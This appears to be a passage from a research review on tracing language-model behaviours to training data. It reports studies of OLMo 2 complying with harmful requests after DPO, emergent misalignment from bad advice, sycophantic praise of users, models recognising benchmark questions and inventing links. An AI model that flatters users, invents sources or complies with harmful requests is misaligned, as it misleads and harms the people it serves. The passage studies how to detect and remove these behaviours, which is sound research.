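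Sindlinger and colleagues tested models with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, on four grammatical phenomena and a large set of facts. Each grammatical test pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one. They ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels out whatever the two have in common.

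Removing the examples lowered accuracy on most of the grammar tested. In the largest model, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54% (guessing would give 50%). But removing sentences beginning "there are few" made a large difference only in models with little training data, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

The next table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the property, for the best of three attribution methods.

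| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Attribution | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | Up to 30% | 100% |
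| Facts, mixed corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | Up to 26% | Lower |

Keyword search was perfect for reflexive pronouns because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so the search looks for that word. With facts, subtracting one test sentence from the other leaves only the answer, "France", and the search returns sentences about France that never mention Paris. Keyword search did much better on facts when it used only the correct sentence.

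Among the attribution methods, K-FAC (a simpler relative of EK-FAC) performed best on grammar and TrackStar performed best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Subtracting the incorrect sentence was essential for reflexives and for words that need a negation. Most practical settings have no such matched pair of correct and incorrect sentences, but a developer studying flattery could make one from a reply that agrees with a mistake and a reply that corrects it.

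The results for facts are harder to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts whose two names appear together at least ten times in the corpus. For the facts the full model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both names, and sentences containing only one if that name was not too common. Accuracy fell by just 3.7 points in the mixed corpus (from 18.8%) and 3.2 points in Wikipedia (from 20.5%).

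These small drops are the net result of larger losses and gains. In the mixed corpus, the full model knew about 113 of 601 facts. The model trained without the sentences lost 52 of these but must also have gained about 30 others. With Wikipedia, the corresponding model lost 261 of about 660 known facts and gained roughly 160. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the gains occurred because removing a name such as Warsaw also removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Chance is another possible explanation, because they trained with only one seed and the two models saw their data in different orders. If models learn some facts in one run but not another even with the same data, some of the 52 lost facts did not depend on the removed sentences, and no attribution method could have traced them to those sentences.

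The highly ranked sentences were often related to the fact without stating it. For the Wikipedia model, K-FAC's top ten contained both names 19% of the time and only one of them 66% of the time. This fits the retraining experiments of Nadkarni and colleagues, where documents with only one of the names also mattered. Less reassuringly, fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, probably because the score normalization favors very short texts.

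### Influential sentences without the property

A sentence can help teach a construction that it doesn't contain. "The boy hurt his knee" shows that "boy" goes with "his", which may help a model choose "himself" over "herself". Sindlinger and colleagues count such a sentence as a miss when they calculate precision, so their figures may understate how well the scores identify causes.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five 67-million-parameter models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, then retrained with the same initial weights and data order. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

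Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword did less harm than removing the influential ones, as did removing 60,000 that contained the phenomenon itself, in the five cases with enough of them to test. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, sentences containing the phenomenon made up less than a fifth of the 60,000 most influential overall.

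This is much better evidence of causation than a list of relevant-looking sentences, and it makes a precision of 30% less worrying, but it is still evidence about groups. Dai and colleagues warn that their experiment doesn't show that the scores predict the size of a removal's effect. The largest losses mostly occurred where the models had barely learned the phenomenon, so they may partly reflect fragile patterns tied to the wording of the test. Even at this size, the experiment required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours.

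Searching for pairs in which the preferred reply agrees with a mistake could miss much of the cause of flattery. Pairs that reward warmth or confidence might also contribute, and a developer would find them only by scoring the whole dataset.

### Finding the source document

Some attribution benchmarks measure something other than how well scores predict retraining. In *DataDignity*, for example, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether methods could find the document that supports a model's answer. They wrote 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles with the help of language models, continued the pretraining of nine open models on them, and asked questions about the articles. A method succeeds if a correct document is among its first ten results. To make keyword matching harder, they added decoy articles with the same topic and style but without the relevant facts, and reworded some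 of the questions.

The best standard search method succeeded 37.3% of the time on average. A ranking model trained for the task, partly on the decoys, reached 52.2%. Neither figure measures a causal effect, and the paper describes influence methods as addressing a complementary question about training.

The two questions can have opposite answers. The models in *DataDignity* trained on paraphrases of each article as well as the original. The paraphrases teach the same facts, so deleting the original might change nothing, but a search method is still right to return it. Conversely, the sentences in Dai and colleagues' experiment affected the models' grammar without being a source for anything. A developer deciding what to delete needs to know the effect, but an auditor checking a copyright claim may only need the source.

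### A fair test for matching, instruments and double machine learning

All of these benchmarks leave out the methods that statisticians would use on an archive of training runs, such as matching, instrumental variables and double machine learning. No published benchmark appears to compare any of these with influence functions on the same data. Building one would be fairly straightforward, because researchers already test such methods on human data by discarding part of the data from a randomized experiment so that the rest is confounded, as suggested earlier for the CausalMix runs. Unlike LaLonde's test, this doesn't require a comparison group from outside the experiment.

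The rule for discarding units is important. Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, keep each unit with probability

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{1}{M} \cdot \frac{P^*(A \mid X)}{P(A)}.$$

*P*(*A*) is the probability of the unit's treatment in the experiment, *P*\*(*A* | *X*) is the probability the evaluator wants that treatment to have in the confounded data, and *M* is the largest value of *P*\*(*A* | *X*)/*P*(*A*). Suppose a developer runs 400 experiments, half on a newer base model and half on an older one, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it includes the 600 pairs. The evaluator wants confounded data in which 80% of the experiments on the newer model and 20% of those on the older one include the pairs.

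| Base model | 600 pairs | Runs | Agreement with mistakes | Chance of keeping | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | With | 100 | 28% | 100% | 100 |
| Newer | Without | 100 | 20% | 25% | 25 |
| Older | With | 100 | 20% | 25% | 25 |
| Older | Without | 100 | 16% | 100% | 100 |

In the full experiment, the average is 24% with the pairs and 18% without them, an effect of 6 points. Among the 250 runs kept, the averages are 26.4% and 16.8%, a misleading gap of 9.6 points. Matching on the base model gives effects of 8 and 4 points, which average to the correct 6.

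This works because the rule keeps equal numbers of newer and older models. An earlier rule, in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020), draws a treatment for each unit from the desired probabilities and keeps the unit if its actual treatment matches. That is fine when half of the units are treated, but if only 30% of the 400 runs had included the pairs, the earlier rule would keep about 76 newer models and 124 older ones, and even perfect matching would give 5.5 points. In one of Keith and colleagues' simulations with 30% treated, 97% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect under their own rule, compared with none under the earlier one.

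Instrumental variables need a different procedure. Suppose a second coin stands in for the contractor's delivery and makes the pairs more likely to enter a run. If the evaluator discarded runs according to whether they used the pairs, the coin would be correlated with the base model in the remaining runs and would no longer be a valid instrument. The evaluator can instead train every configuration both with and without the pairs, then use the coin and the base model together to determine which of the two results to give the estimator.

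For influence functions, the evaluator would compute scores for the 600 pairs in a few trained models, including both base models, and add them up to predict the effect of removal. This method would not use the archive. The comparison is fair only if every method estimates the same quantity, so the benchmark would need to measure a smooth outcome in every run, such as the log-probability difference suggested earlier for MAGIC.

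The evaluator would then repeat the selection many times and compare three things:

- **Bias:** how far the average estimate is from the result of the full experiment.
- **Coverage:** how often a method's 95% interval contains that result. Influence functions don't come with an interval. Repeating them over several seeds would provide one, but it would leave out the error from the approximation itself.
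- **Cost:** the computing time, both with and without the cost of the archive. A company that already has the runs can apply matching almost for free, while one that has to train them would do better to randomize.

If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the full 400-run experiment would have a standard error of 0.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a confounding bias of 3.6 points, but not to rank two methods whose estimates differ by a few tenths of a point.

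Trying several prediction models with double machine learning would also be important. Keith and colleagues tested their design on an experiment from an academic search engine, in which the words of each paper's title and abstract served as a proxy for the confounder. Without adjustment, the average error was 21% of the true effect. Double machine learning reduced it to 13% with boosted decision trees but raised it to 191% with logistic regression. Adjusting for the confounder itself still left an error of 12%, so the boosted trees did about as well as the sample allowed.

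Some of the necessary runs already exist. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation* comes with public results from GPT-2 models trained on 400 random halves of a small dataset, with 20 seeds per half, and similar collections for BERT and an image classifier. An evaluator could treat one passage as the treatment and a related passage as the confounder, and keep mostly the runs that contain both or neither. The effects would be small, though. The sample size would also be 400 rather than 8,000, because runs on the same half share a treatment. Testing a whole slice would require new runs that include or exclude the entire slice.

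The choice of test cases could easily determine which method scores best. If the evaluator hides the base model from the estimators, matching and double machine learning will give estimates close to 9.6 points, while influence functions are unaffected. If the 600 pairs are highly redundant, the influence scores may add up to almost nothing, while matching can still recover the full 6 points. A fair benchmark would include both cases, since a developer with a real archive may well have both problems at once.

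## Tracing post-training behaviors to slices, and checking by retraining

Redundancy is common in post-training, the stages such as SFT and preference training that follow pretraining. Several groups have looked for the slice of data behind a behavior, edited that slice, and retrained the model to see whether the behavior changed. They succeeded with one kind of harmful compliance. But for most of the everyday chatbot habits tested so far, removing the suspected examples had no more effect than removing random ones.

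### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

The clearest success concerns a flaw that nobody introduced on purpose. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, noticed that OLMo 2 7B became more willing to fulfill harmful requests during DPO, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction. In one example, the user asks for a message of no more than 50 words that spreads lies about a competitor. The DPO version complied in 95 of 100 attempts, and the earlier SFT version in none. Without the word limit, both versions always refused.

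Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced this behavior to the 378,000 preference pairs by comparing activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests, and kept the 150 for which only the DPO version complied, and only with the formatting instruction. For each of these, they ran both versions' replies through the SFT model and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful reply. The mean of the 150 differences is a direction *v* that represents the change in behavior. Each preference pair then gets a score for how closely the difference between its own two replies points the same way:

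$$s_i = \cos\big(v,\; a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred reply fulfilled a crude or harmful request and the rejected reply refused. Xiao and Aranguri edited the data in three ways, repeated DPO from the SFT model each time, and measured harmful replies to 120 prompts from real users.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
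| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs (8% of the data) | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

The first row is the best evidence that the original pairs contributed to the behavior. Swapping the labels also teaches the model to refuse, so the 78% includes the effect of that new training. The last row is harder to compare because it probably involved much more data. Twenty models had written the replies, and if all of them contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four models, so the result is weak evidence about which models' replies caused the behavior.

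Ranking the pairs this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using a language model to rate how toxic each reply was. The cheapest method worked best when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the other two worked better when the fewest pairs were removed. Swapping labels slightly lowered math scores, and both kinds of edit made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

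The lowest-ranked pairs showed the opposite pattern, with a preferred reply that refused and a rejected one that complied. Every ranking has a top and a bottom, so finding some pairs that resemble a behavior is not evidence that they caused it, nor does it explain why the opposing pairs failed to prevent it. Opposing examples do seem to weaken one another's effects. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, made the model safer than fine-tuning on the whole collection.

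The effect of preference training also depends on the starting model. Training on Anthropic's harmlessness data made OLMo 3 less safe, even though the preferred reply in each pair was usually the safer one. This is probably because many of the preferred replies were still less safe than what the model would have written on its own. A developer who compares only the two replies in each pair can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

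### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

Researchers have also tested attribution on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad data from a narrow domain, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. This is a convenient test because the researchers know which examples are bad.

An ordinary influence function scores training examples by their effect on specific test replies, which can favor examples that merely share words with those replies. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead score examples by their effect on a direction *v* in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy:

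$$\nabla_\theta \langle v, a(x)\rangle^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_m.$$

The test of Concept Influence used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and retrained the model after removing the top-ranked examples. On every dataset, selecting examples with Concept Influence changed the trait more reliably than selecting them with ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset.

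A much simpler method, Vector Filter, measures how strongly each training example activates the direction and needs no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were math mistakes.

Kowal and colleagues also used these methods on OASST1, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of the English conversations raised a model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The lower "evil" score may be partly due to training on less data, since harmfulness rose with the amount of data. But the benchmark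 result is a clear case of substitution, because the small subset improved the score as much as the full set did.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) examined substitution more closely, using datasets in which every example was bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways. Each filtering result averages 12 runs with different starting weights and data orders. The table below uses WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

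| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned replies, approximate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment by only 5 of the 45 points. Training on a random 5% of the advice, or about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. Almost any small slice could therefore produce the misalignment, and no particular slice of this size was needed. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), which predates *Concept Influence*, similarly found no small subset of examples that was critical to learning a concept.

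The examples still differed widely in influence. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. A developer can see these differences by training on each slice alone, but they mostly disappear when the developer removes one slice and trains on the rest, because the remaining data can make up for it.

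Recognizing bad examples was also different from knowing their effects. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, while EK-FAC, the curvature-based influence method, was noticeably less accurate. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behavior at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

The most influential examples also varied with the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than when they used OLMo's own. An influence ranking therefore depends partly on the starting model, so a developer who switches to a new base model should compute it again.

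### Predicting what DPO will teach

In June 2026, Goodfire announced in *Predictive Data Debugging* that it could predict which behaviors DPO would strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9. The full paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), explains what this number measures. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They grouped the features into clusters and measured how much more each cluster appeared in preferred replies than in rejected ones. The replies came from Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the nonprofit Ai2 built for OLMo 3.

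They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its replies before and after. Across clusters, the predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, such as physics questions, the figure was 58%.

This is a prediction about the whole dataset, and the comparison didn't involve removing any pairs. If the preferred replies contain more bold text and tables, the method can correctly predict an increase in both without showing which pairs are responsible for either. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so it's unclear how well the predictions would hold for very different conversations.

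Bhalla and colleagues tested interventions separately. They first trained a model to mention goblins by altering the data for 5% of the prompts in both SFT and DPO. The model mentioned goblins in about half of its replies, and several changes to training greatly reduced this. They also trained in broader traits, such as overconfidence, and found that filtering out individual tokens worked less well for these traits than for the goblin mentions.

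The researchers then studied a naturally occurring problem in Dolci. In some pairs, the preferred reply goes along with a harmful request, often because the user presents it as fiction, and DPO made the models more likely to comply with such requests. An article about the project (Ai2, 2026) says the researchers traced part of the loss of safety to individual examples. The open data and checkpoints made this possible, because the researchers could change one component and compare the result with the official model.

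The most reliable remedy across four models was reward shaping, which subtracts a concept's score *s* from the reward during training:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

Developers can make *λ* large enough to teach more refusal than the original data contained, so the method's success doesn't measure how much the suspected pairs contributed to the problem.

The method also revealed four narrow behaviors that few people would think to test for. DPO taught the model to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, write questionable fan fiction, recognize benchmark questions, and invent links when asked about sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Even with the fan fiction removed from the preference data, DPO still made the model more willing to write it. Bhalla and colleagues found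 many more stories of this kind in the SFT data and suggest that DPO was amplifying something the model had already learned.

A similar problem arose with sycophancy in general. The SFT model was already highly sycophantic, and DPO barely changed this. Increasing *λ* didn't bring sycophancy below the SFT level, even when *λ* was large enough to damage the model's general abilities. If the model in the running example had started out this way, removing the 600 sycophantic pairs might have changed very little.

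The researchers had difficulty separating related behaviors, even when they could measure them exactly. When they targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, many of the interventions also reduced emoji, tables and dashes. In a treatment-effect study, a treatment meant to reduce bold text may therefore change style in general.

### Habits that survive filtering

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to remove several broader habits from OLMo 3 7B. They began with a version of the model that had completed mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on mathematics, code and reasoning. To save compute, they trained an adapter on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the SFT data. They studied seven behaviors:

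- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every training example for each behavior using a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations), a method based on Goodfire's activation differences, a language model judge, and EK-FAC. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random examples.

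Targeted removal rarely did better than random removal, except for refusal. The results for validating feelings are especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing 50 times that many examples, chosen by any of the methods, didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. Removing the examples chosen by one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly and the model scored low on the other behaviors too.

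One possible explanation is that the ranking methods don't work. Rosser and Lee checked this by planting a slice with a known effect. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
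|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe worked well here, so a basic fault in the methods probably doesn't explain their failure on the ordinary habits. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than activation differences did but left twice as much misalignment. Either the remaining examples differed in their effects, or chance differences between training runs were large. Either way, the share of bad examples that a method finds is a poor substitute for the retraining result.

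The planted slice was also easier to find than most natural ones. It accounted for the entire behavior, and the bad advice looked different from the other data. A method can pass this test and still fail to find a cause spread over thousands of ordinary-looking examples.

The next experiment removed nearly all of the examples that resembled the behaviors. Rosser and Lee trained one model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both models still gave liberal answers and presented both sides of issues. They used bold text and validated feelings less often than the model trained on the full mixture, and refusal didn't increase. Coding problems could therefore substitute for conversations about politics in producing the political behaviors. A developer would not discover this by searching the dataset for political content.

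The results for refusal were closer to what one would expect if a particular slice had taught it. Removing the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest reduced refusal, and adding the top-ranked quarter to the coding-only data brought it back. The two experiments together are much stronger evidence than removal alone.

Refusal can also distort measurements of other behaviors. In one large set of questions about AI values, the reply that best expresses a value such as respect for intellectual property is often a refusal. For many leading models, how highly a value ranks correlates strongly with how often the top-rated replies for that value are refusals. The correlation is positive for Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A slice that changes only refusal could therefore appear to change dozens of values. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing questions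 that models are unlikely to refuse, but some of the correlation remains.

### Two explanations, and the replies

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their negative results, and under either one, no small slice of the data is necessary for the habits to appear. SFT may teach the habits through weak signals spread across all of the data. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have the habits as part of an assistant persona, which almost any SFT data may be enough to bring out.

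They favor the second explanation for most of the habits. OLMo 3's mid-training includes instruction-following data from Tülu 3, which is also a source of its SFT data. The mid-trained model often failed to act as an assistant, giving a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their SFT and 98% for the published model. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay" or counted only usable answers, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some habits the gap disappeared. Much of the apparent change in political or ethical habits was therefore a change in whether the model answered the question.

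The same figures are a reason for caution about the negative results. The adapter gives usable answers only half the time, so it is an imperfect substitute for full SFT, from which a model may learn habits that it does not learn from this shortened version.

Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the experiment on the model from before mid-training, with four times as much training. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially when they removed 10% of the data to reduce the habit of validating feelings. Training on narrow data also reproduced fewer of the habits. This supports the idea that mid-training had already prepared the persona, but models with lower scores for a habit were often worse assistants in general, which confounds the comparison.

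Their experiment with bold text has drawn the most specific challenge. They deleted the bold markers from the training examples, and the share of replies with bold text did not fall. A commenter who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help found that deleting the markers did reduce bold text when the edit covered the right data rather than only the coding examples. The commenter also couldn't reproduce the original increase in replies with bold text, from 29% in the starting model to 96% in the fine-tuned one. In the replication, the starting model already used bold text in 69% of its replies, perhaps because the questions were different. The commenter warned that the replication might have subtle errors too, so it's still unclear whether filtering can remove this behavior.

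Another commenter compared the results with *Phantom Transfer*, a paper on hidden traits in training data. In that paper, a trait such as a fondness for Catholicism persisted even after researchers removed every example that seemed likely to teach it. The commenter thought small cues throughout the text had strengthened a persona that already had the trait. One of the researchers behind the OLMo experiments replied that each example might instead favor Catholicism slightly, in ways an expert could recognize. Expert judgment could help with filtering only if this second explanation is right.

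The same behavior may arise at different training stages in different models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties in Gemini seem to come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautions that this may not apply to other models. In OLMo 2, for example, compliance with harmful requests appeared during DPO. A developer should therefore test the model after each stage before deciding which dataset to search.

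### The same examples with different edits

In Luo and colleagues' abstention experiment, rewriting replies worked, but deleting or doubling the same examples did not. Other changes to their weight didn't help either, since the effect did not grow steadily with weight.

They repeated the comparison for refusal in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. The unedited model scored 0.841.

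| Edit | Examples scored as raising refusal | Examples scored as lowering refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite replies as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite replies as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal lowered the score less than deleting random examples did, and doubling them lowered it slightly. Rewriting the same examples to show compliance halved the score.

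However, much of that effect came from the new replies rather than the choice of examples. Rewriting random examples as compliance also lowered the HarmBench score considerably. On another set of harmful requests, it lowered the safety score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as much as rewriting the examples that supposedly raised refusal (0.334). Rewriting those examples as refusals improved several safety scores, but the model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

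These results may be compatible with Rosser and Lee's finding that filtering can reduce refusal, because the two studies differ in several ways. Luo and colleagues used a different starting model and selected examples with influence functions, whereas the judge and the probe worked best in Rosser and Lee's study. Luo and colleagues also edited only a small part of the data, 2.5% by default in the abstention experiments, while Rosser and Lee removed 10% or 25%. If refusal examples can substitute for one another, removing a few of them may have no visible effect even though removing most of them does.

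Luo and colleagues also found that the examples most similar to a behavior aren't always the best ones to edit. They selected training examples whose activations were strongly associated with unanswerable questions. Rewriting the replies as abstentions did little, probably because many already contained an abstention. Influence functions selected more examples where the original reply answered the question anyway, which left more to change.

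### Designing comparisons that allow for substitution

These experiments show that it is risky to define a treatment by searching for examples that look like the outcome. A developer studying flattery should compare the 600 pairs with a random slice of the same size, as both Paulo et al. and Rosser and Lee did. They should also test slices with no obvious connection to flattery, such as coding problems, because those may also cause it.

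Substitution also makes overlap harder to achieve. Suppose pairs rewarding agreement and pairs rewarding warmth can each teach flattery, and every run in an archive includes at least one of these slices. Matching or double machine learning might correctly estimate that removing the agreement pairs has little effect when the warmth pairs remain. Estimating the effect of removing both would require new runs with neither slice.

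Comparing runs whose earlier checkpoints flattered users about equally often helps account for what each starting model had already learned. But Rosser and Lee's results show that the developer must first check that the early model is answering the questions. A model that mostly wanders off topic will rarely flatter users, even if it would start doing so as soon as it learned to reply properly.
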